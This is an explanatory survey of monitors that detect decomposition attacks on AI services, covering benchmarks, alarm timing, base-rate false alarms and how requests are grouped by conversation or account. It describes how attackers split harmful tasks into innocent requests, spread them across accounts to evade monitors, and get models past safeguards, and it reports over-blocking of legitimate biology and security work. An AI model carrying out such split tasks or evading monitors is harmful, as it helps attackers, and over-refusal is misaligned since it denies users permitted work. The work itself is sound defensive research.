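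He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, combine reading with adding. Their language model describes each step of an agent's work in a fixed set of fields, such as whether the step fits the agent's role. A formula then turns the fields into a deviation score u and updates a running total:

new s = γs + u,

where γ sets how much of the old total carries over. An investigator can replay the calculation and see which steps raised the total, which is harder with a single verdict from a model. With the two larger models they tried, the monitor left at least 95.8% of normal runs unflagged on each of three kinds of task, though there were only 80 normal runs altogether.

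This monitor measures how far an agent has strayed from the task its user authorised. In a decomposition attack, the user is the attacker, so an agent that follows instructions never strays. The monitor would need a different standard to detect these attacks.

### Tests on split tasks

The Oxford transcripts of split tasks build on DecomposedHarm, a dataset that Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues published in 2025. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, they rewrote harmful agent tasks as series of seemingly harmless requests, which people then checked. The dataset's agent section has 582 harmful series and 583 ordinary ones. Each harmful series contains three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven, and a label marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable.

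Chen and colleagues also proposed a cheap monitor that reads the user's requests so far, estimates the probability of harmful intent after each one, and stops the conversation when the estimate crosses a threshold. They tried ten models and found that a small one with a well-designed prompt beat reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. Their scoring counts any alarm at or before the marked request as a success, so a monitor gets full credit even if it stops a conversation at the first request.

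The Oxford researchers reran the nine versions of this monitor's prompt on their own transcripts. With Gemma 4, five of the nine caught between 93% and 95% of split tasks while flagging at most 10% of ordinary conversations. The other four, which all included worked examples, had no usable threshold. Two of those four became usable with Qwen3.6, so a prompt tested on one model may not work on another.

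Chen and colleagues found that inserting unrelated requests made split tasks harder to recognise. In the Oxford version of this test, recall with Gemma 4 fell by only one to five percentage points. But that test added about three unrelated requests, on average, to a series of seven, whereas a real account may contain hundreds.

All nine models that the Oxford researchers compared had a higher AUC, by 0.03 to 0.09, when they read the history than when they saw only the agent's latest message. But Gemma 4 had an AUC of 0.90 even with only the latest message, so many of the individual steps must have looked suspicious. A high score on these tasks therefore doesn't prove that a monitor can recognise a purpose that no single step reveals.

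In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried to make the individual steps more innocent. Their benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks designed from the start to be split. They wrote 101 templates by hand, each a graph of steps that depend on one another, and filled in the steps from a catalogue of 335 ordinary actions, such as querying a database or posting a message. GPT-4o then divided each task into three to nine requests, averaging six. Three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, judged each request on its own and labelled about 97% of them benign.

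Kothamasu and colleagues gave these tasks to seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In the split version, the researchers cleared the conversation after every request, as if each request had come from a different account.

| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks refused, six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Tasks fully completed, six agents | 2.8% or less | 42.7–68.3% |
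| Tasks refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Tasks fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

When a split task failed, the cause was usually a mistake by the agent and not a refusal.

If a guard model flags 3% of such requests and 2% of ordinary ones, its flags on a six-request task provide only 0.013 nats of evidence on average, so nearly all the usable evidence would be in the combination of requests. Kothamasu and colleagues left defences to future work and did not test a monitor that reads the requests together.

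### When more history hurts

Earlier messages helped a second detector that Qiu and Li tested. When it judged each turn alone, it flagged 51.2% of harmless conversations. With the user's earlier messages included, it flagged 22.0% and missed fewer attacks. The attacks used word-substitution codes spread over several turns, so a single turn often contained only part of the instruction.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), by contrast, concludes that extra context made a language-model judge flag more runs without making it better at telling unsafe runs from safe ones. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the judge on agents that sometimes broke safety rules during ordinary work, for example by emailing out confidential data. Judging each action alone, it caught 52.6% of the runs that ended in a violation and flagged 38.2% of the safe ones. With the three most recent actions added to its prompt,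 it caught 57.9% but flagged 47.1% of the safe runs.

The test contained only 72 runs, and the change amounts to two more violations caught and three more safe runs flagged, which could easily be chance. The agents also drifted into violations by themselves, with no attacker dividing up the work.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's own monitor did much better, catching 94.7% of violations and flagging 11.8% of safe runs. It keeps a short summary of each run: the most sensitive data the agent has touched, the most powerful tool it has used and whether the agent's actions can be undone. It then looks up how often runs with the same type of task and the same summary later lead to a violation.

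The type of task may explain most of this success. In the data, every communication task and 80% of data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 3% to 4% of technical tasks. Flagging every communication and data-handling task, without reading any of the actions, would have caught 97% of violations across all 357 runs and flagged 12% of safe runs.

History can also mislead a monitor that is asked to rate the wrong thing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* includes prompt injections, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent reads. Every transcript in this part of the benchmark contains a malicious instruction, but in the harmless ones the agent ignores it. With Gemma 4, the monitor that rated the overall intention of the conversation had an AUC of 0.52, close to guessing, while the one that saw only the agent's latest message reached 0.92.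 A monitor that saw the whole history but rated the agent's latest action reached 0.99.

He and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about agents that take plausible steps without completing the task, or carry on after completing it. In their tests, general safety judges missed nearly all such runs, whether they saw one step, three steps or the full record. The researchers argue that a longer record helps only if the monitor has something specific to compare it with.

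### Early, timely and late alarms

Premise 3 of the argument for accumulation is that enough evidence arrives before the harm is done. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tests this by giving a monitor credit only if its first alarm falls inside the harm window, which ends with the tool call that carries out the attacker's goal.

In one transcript, a user leads an agent through the theft of a company's financial data, with unrelated requests mixed in. The transcript has 72 messages, numbered from 0, and its harm window runs from messages 25 to 68.

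| Message with the first alarm | What the agent is doing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Announcing a web search | Early |
| 14 | Drafting a deceptive email | Early |
| 25 | Announcing that it will send the email | Timely |
| 67 | Announcing that it will pass on the stolen data | Timely |
| 71 | Reporting that it has finished | Late |

AUC doesn't measure how early a monitor raises the alarm because it uses only the highest rating each transcript receives. A monitor that rates message 1 a 10 gets the same AUC as one that doesn't give a 10 until message 71.

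The window for a timely alarm is generous. An alarm at message 67 counts because the data has not yet left the company, but by then the agent has already collected employees' passwords and used them to log in.

The Oxford researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. The table below shows results for five of them with Gemma 4, on the 1,059 harmful transcripts of split tasks that have a harm window. The third column uses the threshold that placed the most first alarms inside the window, chosen from those that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts. The last four columns use a threshold that the researchers set beforehand using 58 other harmless transcripts.

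| What the monitor judges | AUC | In window, best threshold | Early | In window | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message, seen alone | 0.90 | 33% | 44% | 33% | 1% | 22% |
| Overall purpose, from the whole history | 0.96 | 17% | 89% | 4% | 1% | 6% |
| Latest agent action, given the whole history | 0.95 | 43% | 74% | 21% | 1% | 4% |
| Suspicious quotations picked from the history | 0.95 | 50% | 52% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
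| User requests and tool outputs (a DecomposedHarm prompt) | 0.95 | 14% | 91% | 3% | 1% | 6% |

The monitor with the highest AUC was one of the worst at timing its alarms. Using the best threshold overstates the monitors' performance, because the researchers chose it after seeing the results. With a threshold set in advance, the monitor that saw only the latest message raised more alarms in the window than the one that judged the same kind of action with the whole history. This held when the researchers averaged over 500 random choices of the harmless transcripts used to set the threshold. But the monitor that saw only the latest message also missed far more attacks overall.

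Some early alarms missed the window by a single message. The window opens when the agent responds, but the monitor that judged overall purpose often reacted to the user's request just before the agent committed to carrying it out. Counting only the ratings of the agent's messages raised this monitor's best score from 17% to 41%. For a service that wants to stop the agent, an alarm at the request would be at least as useful as one at the response.

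Hardly any alarms were late. These monitors are much faster than the CUSUM in the invented service, which needed more than a hundred campaign requests to raise an alarm, but they raise far more false alarms. With the threshold set in advance, the general-purpose monitor caught 94% of split tasks and flagged 8% of harmless transcripts. An alarm from it therefore provides about 2.5 nats of evidence, well short of the 9.2 needed for even odds in the invented service.

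### Whether an early alarm is an error

The Oxford researchers treat an alarm before the first harmful act as a fault, even though it could help prevent harm, because a monitor that stops work too soon would disrupt honest users. They examined 21 alarms that came more than one message before the window to find out what had triggered them. Eighteen were triggered by preparation, such as drafting a forged document or looking up a private individual. Two were triggered by steps that were already harmful, so the window should have opened sooner. Only one had no reasonable basis.

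On this evidence, the in-window scores understate how well the monitors detect attacks. The early alarms may still be unjustified, because an honest user might make the same preparations. A company that trains its staff to recognise phishing might also ask an agent to draft a deceptive email and send it to employees. A thief's requests would differ from the company's only when the agent uses the collected passwords, and by then the harm has begun, so in such a case the service cannot raise an alarm that is both early and well founded.

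The benchmark doesn't measure how often early alarms would flag people like the trainer. Its harmless transcripts are ordinary multi-step tasks rather than legitimate work that begins like an attack. Histories that match an attack up to the window but turn out to be innocent would provide a fairer test.

The closest thing in the Oxford researchers' collection is a set of 1,644 transcripts, each of which copies a harmful transcript up to a point where the agent refuses to continue. When the refusal came at the start of the window, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts on most models. The monitor that judged overall purpose flagged at least 82% on nearly every model, and usually rated the refusal itself 8 or higher.

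The researchers count these as false alarms because the agent had done nothing harmful, which is right if the monitor is supposed to judge the agent's conduct. But the user in these transcripts is still an attacker. If the monitor is supposed to judge the user's conduct, as it would be for a service looking for campaigns, the alarms are correct, and the agent's refusal is useful evidence when judging what the same user asks next.

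How much an early alarm disrupts honest users also depends on how the service responds. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes TrajSafe, a monitor that can either let each turn pass or choose one of eleven interventions. These include adding a warning, asking a question that would reveal the user's intent, limiting the detail of the answer, steering the conversation towards a legitimate goal and refusing. An honest user can answer a question in a few seconds, so the service can reasonably ask one on weak evidence. Questions are less effective against users who are willing to lie, as many of the attackers in the Cisco Talos logs were.

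### Stopping the answer that completes the task

The harm window assumes that the agent carries out the attack where the monitor can see it. In many decomposition attacks, the model only answers questions and the attacker combines the answers elsewhere. The log then contains no final harmful act, and the service can intervene only before it delivers the last answer the attacker needs.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, designed a monitor called TurnGate for this deadline. It considers the model's proposed answer as well as the conversation so far. Its target, as *One Turn Too Late* defines it, is the earliest turn at which delivering the answer would make the whole exchange sufficient for a harmful action. In the notation of the definition of a decomposition attack, if S is the set of answers delivered so far and a is the next one, TurnGate should step in when

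G(K, S) = 0 but G(K, S with a added) = 1.

If a harmful task needs five pieces, an ideal monitor of this kind allows four and blocks the fifth. Anyone who needs up to four of them for honest work can still get them all, which is a large advantage over a monitor that reacts to the first sign of preparation.

The weakness is that the service doesn't know K, what the attacker can already do. An expert who lacks only three of the five pieces succeeds at the third answer, but the monitor doesn't act until the fifth. An attacker stopped after four pieces may be able to get the last one from another model. The service could assume that every user is an expert and stop sooner, but it would turn away more honest users.

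Judging whether a set is complete is also hard. Sun and colleagues tested a language model that, when its threshold was low enough to catch every complete set, also classified nearly half of the incomplete ones as complete. If TurnGate made similar errors, it would often stop people who were still missing a piece.

Shen and colleagues released a dataset of 400 benign and 400 harmful cases, each played out 20 times, for 16,000 conversations in total. Because the 20 versions of a case are not independent tests, a monitor that raised no false alarms on any of the 400 benign cases could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 0.75%.

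Deciding when to raise the alarm is simpler when the harmful result takes shape within the session. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studies users who build a hateful picture story from images that each look innocent. Its monitor reads all the user's inputs in order before the service generates the next image, and it can block the request and end the session. It achieved high recall with very few false alarms. The monitor can recognize a hateful story from the inputs alone, but the pieces of a split task may make sense together only to someone who knows what the attacker plans to do with them.

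### What simulated transcripts leave untested

In the Oxford transcripts of split tasks, Gemma 4 wrote every agent message and made up the tool outputs. The researchers also showed it the attacker's goal so that it would interpret the requests as the attacker intended. As a result, the simulated agent sometimes acted on the goal before the user had asked for the decisive step. With a real agent that didn't know the goal, signs of it might appear later, which would leave a monitor less time to raise the alarm.

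To check whether showing the model the goal mattered, the researchers regenerated 50 harmful transcripts without it. The monitor that judged overall purpose flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before, and its first alarms came at the same median position. But the user's messages, which were identical in both versions, triggered 34 of those 40 first alarms. The check therefore provides little evidence about monitors that judge the agent's actions, which had the best scores for timing.

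For the split tasks, the start of the harm window is Claude Opus 5's judgment. When a second model labelled 40 of the transcripts, it chose exactly the same message in 27. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful transcripts, so the researchers left these out of the timing results.

Testing on recorded transcripts also hides the effect of the monitor's delay. On a live service, the agent may act while the monitor is still reading. The judge that Dhodapkar and Pishori tested took about 0.6 seconds per step, so a service would have to delay every action by that much or accept that some alarms will come after the action they were meant to prevent. The simulated users also send the same requests whatever the agent replies, whereas a person would retry after a failure or change the plan.

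DecompBench could fill some of these gaps. Its agents operate working databases and file stores, and each request looks much more innocent on its own. Researchers could join each task's requests into one history and run a monitor that reads it. They would first have to add harmless tasks of similar length and complexity, because every task Kothamasu and colleagues built is harmful, so the benchmark can't yet measure false alarms.

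## False alarms when attackers are rare

A monitor can do well on a benchmark and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm on a real service. In the University of Oxford tests, one monitor caught 94% of split tasks and flagged 8% of harmless transcripts. If half of all transcripts are harmful, about 92% of its alarms are right. If the same rates held for accounts in the invented service, the monitor would flag 94 campaigns and about 80,000 ordinary accounts, so about one alarm in 850 would be right.

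The monitor is the same in both cases, but attackers are much rarer in the second. For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reports recall at a fixed false-alarm rate instead of the F1 score, which combines recall with precision. Premise 4 requires the false alarms to be tolerable, but even this measure can't show whether they are.

### The base-rate argument

Let π be the share of accounts that run campaigns, r the recall and f the share of ordinary accounts that the monitor flags. Correct alarms then fall on πr of all accounts and false ones on (1 − π)f, so by Bayes' rule

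precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

In the invented service, π is 1 in 10,000. With a recall of 90%, the formula gives the following results.

| False-alarm rate per account | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

Better recall hardly reduces the share of alerts that are false. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, only 1% of a monitor's alerts would be correct even if it caught all 100 campaigns.

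Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the network's only security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. The officer might have time to check them all but would soon learn to ignore them. Axelsson cites research on power-station and factory control rooms suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

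He then compared his requirement with published test results. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high, while the best detectors of known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement. He concluded that the main limit on intrusion detection is how well a system suppresses false alarms, not how well it recognises attacks.

Axelsson admits that he guessed how common intrusions are, and the operator of an AI service doesn't know how many campaigns it faces either. This uncertainty is no reason for optimism, because precision could be lower than estimated as well as higher. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the invented service's precision is 47% with 100 campaigns. It would be 90% with 1,000 campaigns, but only 8% with 10.

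Another reply is to have the detector judge the whole trail of records, which gives it more evidence for each decision. Axelsson assumed that an intrusion affects ten records, but he notes that someone using a stolen identity may leave far more. Six weakly suspicious requests, however, would still provide very little evidence.

An alarm that is probably wrong can still be useful. With a precision of 0.9%, an alarm raises the probability that an account is running a campaign about ninetyfold, from 0.01% to 0.9%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* says that acting on every alarm is too costly, but that ignoring alarms makes a detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies", in which the defender waits before acting on an alarm. An AI service could collect more evidence during the wait, but the attacker might finish the campaign in that time.

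### Rates per request, conversation, account and day

If a monitor wrongly flags each ordinary request with probability f, independently of the others, the chance that it flags an ordinary user at least once in n requests is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose each account in the invented service sends 20 requests a day, in four conversations of five requests each. The table compares two monitors whose false-alarm rates could both be described as "1 in 10,000".

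| Unit | 1 in 10,000 requests | 1 in 10,000 accounts per year |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 73 million |
| Conversation | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 15 million |
| Account, over a day | 1 in 500 | 1 in 3.7 million |
| Account, over a year | 52% | 1 in 10,000 |
| False alarms across the service | 2,000 a day | about two a week |

To calculate a monitor's precision, false alarms and campaigns must be counted over the same period. A monitor that flags 1 in 10,000 of a million ordinary accounts every day raises about 36,500 false alarms a year. If 100 campaigns take place that year and the monitor catches 90, its precision is about 0.25%. Counting only one day's 100 false alarms against the year's 90 catches would give a misleading 47%.

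The conversion also assumes that errors fall at random, but real errors cluster. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes an example from the system card (a developer's safety documentation) for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic estimated that a safeguard meant to limit help with developing advanced AI models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If the affected requests were spread at random, 95% of organisations sending 10,000 requests each would have at least one affected. If they all came from 0.1% of organisations with average traffic, about 30% of those organisations' requests would be affected. Anthropic had planned to apply the safeguard without telling users, but reversed that decision within 48 hours.

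### Screening every account at once

Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm on one account, however long the service watches it. If that limit is 1 in 10,000, the service should still expect up to 100 false alarms among its 1,000,000 accounts, and up to another 100 for every million new accounts.

A stricter threshold is one remedy. Suppose the service wants at most a 10% chance of any false alarm. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the service can divide the 10% equally among the accounts, giving each a false-alarm chance of at most 1 in 10 million. This raises the threshold from 9.2 to 16.1 nats, and an average campaign takes about 190 requests to reach it instead of 109.

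A service that catches 90 attackers can probably tolerate a few mistakes, so this may be stricter than necessary. It could instead limit the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of alarms that are wrong. Suppose each account has a score that averages at most 1 in ordinary use, like the running likelihood ratio in Wald's test. To keep the false discovery rate at or below q among N accounts, the service finds the largest number k for which at least k accounts score

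N / (qk)

or more, and flags those k accounts.

To see why this works, consider an ordinary account on the list. Its score is at least N / (qk), so the 1/k it adds to the share of wrong alarms is at most q/N times its score. There are at most N ordinary accounts and their scores average at most 1, so the share of wrong alarms is at most q on average.

With q at 10% and 90 accounts on the list, each account needs a score of about 111,000, or 11.6 nats, which a campaign reaches after about 140 requests. If only one account is on the list, it needs 16.1 nats, the same as under the stricter rule.

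The guarantee covers a single list based on the scores at that time. If the service acts on a new list every week, the share of alarms that are false over the year can exceed 10%, because the same campaigns may appear repeatedly while the innocent accounts change. Like Ville's inequality, the guarantee also covers only honest users who fit the service's model of ordinary use.

### Who gets flagged

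False alarms are most frequent for people whose work resembles misuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested one of Anthropic's early classifiers on two sets of harmless chemistry questions. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general knowledge test and 26% of those from a much harder test written by experts. If experts asked 1% of a service's chemistry questions and everyone else asked the easier kind, the overall false-alarm rate would be 1.7%, but experts would get 15% of the false alarms. Larger classifiers did better on the expert questions, so some of these errors came from the classifier's limited ability in chemistry.

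Better understanding won't help when the honest request and the harmful one are the same. In its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic describes activities such as developing exploits and gaining access to systems by unexpected means as part of security professionals' day-to-day work. It says these activities differ from attacks in who is doing them and with what authorisation. Biologists have the same problem. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

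Teachers and trainers also ask about attacks so they can explain them. Anthropic counts security education and awareness training as benign and doesn't intend to block them, but some of these requests fall within the safety margin anyway. Ordinary programmers may be affected too. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes complaints from developers and researchers that a new classifier was blocking harmless requests.

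Tests that draw their harmless examples from random traffic include few such people, so they make a detector look better than it is. For instance, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) hid attacks among recordings of coding and web tasks, and at one setting its monitor refused 1.47% of the harmless conversations. At that rate, the invented service would refuse about 59,000 harmless conversations a day, and the rate among security testers would probably be higher.

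Testing a monitor on random traffic can be misleading. In the earlier example of a three-piece task, 100 campaigns and 100 honest professionals all ask for the full set. A monitor that flags every complete set has a false-alarm rate of only about 1 in 10,000 accounts, yet half of its alarms are wrong. Researchers who tested it on 5,000 random ordinary accounts would have about a 60% chance of seeing no false alarms, even though it would flag every one of the professionals.

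Precision would be lower still if campaigns were rarer. With 10 campaigns and the same 100 professionals, only 9% of alarms would be right.

The service could reduce false alarms by checking who its users are. If it verified 80 of the professionals and exempted them from this alarm, 83% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Anthropic runs verification programmes for security and life-science professionals, but warns that verified security staff may still be blocked from work they have permission to do. Exemptions also make a verified account more valuable to steal.

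### Matching the response to the evidence

How many false alarms a service can afford depends on what it does after an alarm. Let B be the harm it prevents by acting on a campaign, and C the damage it does by acting on an honest account. Acting is worthwhile on average when

precision > C / (B + C),

or equivalently when there are fewer than B/C wrong alarms for each right one. The table applies this to the invented service with a recall of 90%. The values of B/C are also invented.

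| Response | Wrong alarms accepted per right one (B/C) | Highest false-alarm rate per account | Ordinary accounts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second automated check | 1,000 | 9% | 90,000 |
| Refusing a request | 100 | 0.9% | 9,000 |
| Review by a person | 20 | 0.18% | 1,800 |
| Suspending the account | 0.1 | 1 in 111,000 | 9 |

Silent logging could cover every account because users don't notice it, though storage and privacy are limits. But logging alone doesn't stop an attack, so it is useful only if the service can act on the logs before the campaign ends.

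Anthropic's decisions about biology follow similar reasoning. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions because the company thought misuse could be catastrophic, which makes B very large. Anthropic also reduced C by sending blocked questions to a less capable model instead of leaving them unanswered. Someone asking about a blood test loses little from this, but a drug developer loses much more, and in August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

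A service can overestimate B if attackers have other sources of help. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so blocking the technique would have prevented little harm. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but causes more false alarms during routine coding. The US government had imposed export controls on the model after learning of the Amazon report, which gave Anthropic another reason to act.

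A service can also vary its threshold from user to user. Anthropic says it may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break its rules, and remove them after a period with few or no violations. By Bayes' rule, a flag is more likely to be correct in a group where attackers are more common. If a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, 0.9% of its flags are correct across the invented service, compared with 48% in a group where one account in a hundred is running a campaign.

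### Checking in stages

A first monitor can create such a group for a second one. Suppose the first takes little compute and flags 95% of campaigns and 1% of ordinary accounts, so it passes on 95 campaigns and about 10,000 ordinary accounts. If the second takes more compute and flags the same percentages of the accounts it receives, about 90 campaigns and 100 ordinary accounts remain. Together, the two monitors achieve the 90% recall and 1 in 10,000 false-alarm rate from the earlier table, and the second examines only about 1% of all accounts.

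Face-detection software has long used the same principle. *Robust Real-time Extraction of Fiducial Facial Feature Points using Haar-like Features* (2015) gives an example with 15 stages, each of which keeps 99.5% of faces and half of the other image regions. Together, the stages keep about 93% of faces and only about 3 in 100,000 of the other regions. Because recall also falls at every stage, each one must miss very few faces.

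The rates multiply like this only if each stage performs as stated on the cases that reach it. If the same thing misleads both monitors, the second corrects fewer of the first one's mistakes. Suppose the 10,000 ordinary accounts include the 100 professionals from the three-piece example, and the second monitor flags all of them as well as 1% of the rest. False alarms would then rise from 100 to 199, and precision would fall from 47% to 31%.

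*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each reply, Claude briefly assesses whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request and gives it a priority score for human review. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. With Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

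These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't show how much real misuse the check catches. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the check would flag 40,000 harmless conversations a day in the invented service, far too many for people to read. Reviewers can use the priority score to start with the worst cases.

Human reviewers make mistakes, so Bayes' rule applies to them too. Suppose they misjudge 5% of campaigns and 5% of harmless accounts, and spend half an hour on each account. Reviewing the 190 accounts left by the two-stage check takes 95 hours, and about 94% of the accounts they confirm as campaigns really are. If they instead review every account flagged by a single monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, they need about 5,000 hours, and only 15% of the accounts they confirm are campaigns.

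Anthropic discovered that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, then reviewed those exchanges in stages. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an automated screen flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 62 remained after the company removed those from known sources. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. These 62 alarms were therefore apparently all false, even though there was only one for every 2 million exchanges. Bayes' rule predicts this when there is little or nothing to find, but the review could not reveal misuse that the automated screen had missed.

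### What Anthropic's figures show

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This flag rate counts correct and mistaken blocks together. It is far above the 0.05% of production traffic that Cunningham and colleagues reported for their classifiers, though the two figures use different units and cover different safeguards.

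Later announcements give only relative changes. The August update cut biology blocks by about 85%. In September, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but was still more likely than Opus 5 to trigger its safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Without a current absolute rate, we can't tell from these percentages how many honest users are still affected.

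Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (January 2026 edition) and 690,000 in the six months before that (August 2025 edition).

In the first half of 2026, banned users made 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher than 0.4%, because some innocent people never appeal. It is probably lower than 11%, because people who believe a ban was a mistake are more likely to appeal than people who know they broke the rules.

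Neither percentage measures how well Anthropic detects split misuse, because the company also bans people for opening accounts from unsupported locations or breaking its terms of service, and it doesn't break down bans or appeals by reason. It also doesn't publish how many people review flagged accounts or how many accounts each reviewer can handle.

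## Whose requests are added together

Every monitor described so far adds up evidence over some set of requests, its *unit of accumulation*, which is usually one conversation or one account. Premise 2 of the argument for accumulation is that the service can tell which requests belong together, so the unit has to roughly match a campaign.

Sun and colleagues distinguish a *visible group* (requests that the service can link) from an *access coalition* (requests whose answers all reach the same party). A monitor would ideally add together the requests in each access coalition, but attackers combine the answers outside the service, so it has to use visible groups instead. These may split one attacker's requests across several groups or put unrelated people's requests in the same group.

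### Two ways to get the unit wrong

A detector needs to group requests widely enough that it doesn't split a campaign into parts that each look harmless, but not so widely that it merges the requests of strangers, who may then look like one attacker.

| Unit | Splits a campaign when | Merges strangers when |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The attacker starts a new conversation | Several people share one conversation, which is rare |
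| Recent window of an account | Other requests push earlier steps out of the window | Several people share the account |
| Account | The attacker uses several accounts | Several people share the account |
| Cluster of similar requests across accounts | The steps don't resemble one another | Honest users ask about the same subject |
| All traffic | The service deletes old records | Always |

In the invented service, a rule that acts on three flags in twenty requests catches 32% of campaigns that stay on one account. If the attacker splits the twenty requests evenly across four accounts, the rule catches only 3.4%. With ten accounts it catches none, because each account sends only two requests and can't reach three flags.

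If the monitor wrongly merges five ordinary accounts that have sent twenty requests each, the chance of at least three flags rises from 0.7% for a single account to 32% for the group, and a false alarm affects five people. The service could require more flags for larger groups, but a campaign is hard to notice in a large group. Ten ordinary accounts with twenty requests each receive 4 flags on average. If one of the ten is running a campaign, the average rises to 5.6, but the total typically varies by about 2 by chance.

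Merging accounts does even more damage when the evidence is a combination of requests. In the earlier example of a three-piece task, only one ordinary account in a million asks for all three pieces, but in about one in 1,100 random groups of ten accounts, the members together ask for all three.

If the service adds together requests from all accounts, every set of pieces is complete. About 10,000 ordinary accounts ask for each piece, so about a trillion combinations of three accounts cover the full set. If 100 campaigns each spread their pieces over three accounts, the service has to find 100 real combinations among a trillion accidental ones. It would need about 23 nats of evidence that three particular accounts belong together just to reach even odds.

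### Each account's most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues grouped requests by account in their 2025 study. They first needed questions worth splitting, meaning ones that strong models refuse and weak models get wrong. Existing collections were unsuitable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one called WMDP rather than refusing them.

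A procedure called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses used GPT-4.1 to rewrite WMDP's multiple-choice questions to make them harder and more harmful. It kept a rewritten question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused to give it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five attempts. Only 50 biology questions remained from 4,800 candidates. The procedure treated the answer the strong models agreed on as correct, so some of the official answers may be wrong.

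The attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that did no better than guessing on these questions by itself. When it split the questions into pieces for GPT-5 to answer, the best version of the attack got 50.6% of the questions right. Asking GPT-5 directly got 1.3%, because it usually refused, and the best of four jailbreak methods got 18.7%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, splitting and jailbreaking both got about 46%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

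For the detection tests, Brown and colleagues also split the original WMDP questions and labelled those pieces harmless. On single pieces, the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B had an AUC of 0.60 off the shelf and 0.76 after training on a fifth of the data. The same training raised its AUC on jailbreak prompts from 0.71 to 0.89.

The simplest stateful defence tested was a window containing each user's latest requests. The classifier could read only about 30 at a time. This worked when half of the attacker's requests were harmful but failed when the attacker mixed in many harmless ones. If one request in 100 is harmful and the harmful ones arrive at random, the 29 requests before a harmful one are all harmless about 75% of the time. In those cases, the window contains no earlier harmful request to combine with the latest one.

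The improved defence keeps the 30 requests from each account that the trained classifier scored as most harmful, however old they are. When a new request arrives, a model reads the stored requests and labels the user as harmful or benign. If the label is "harmful", the service refuses everything the user asks from then on.

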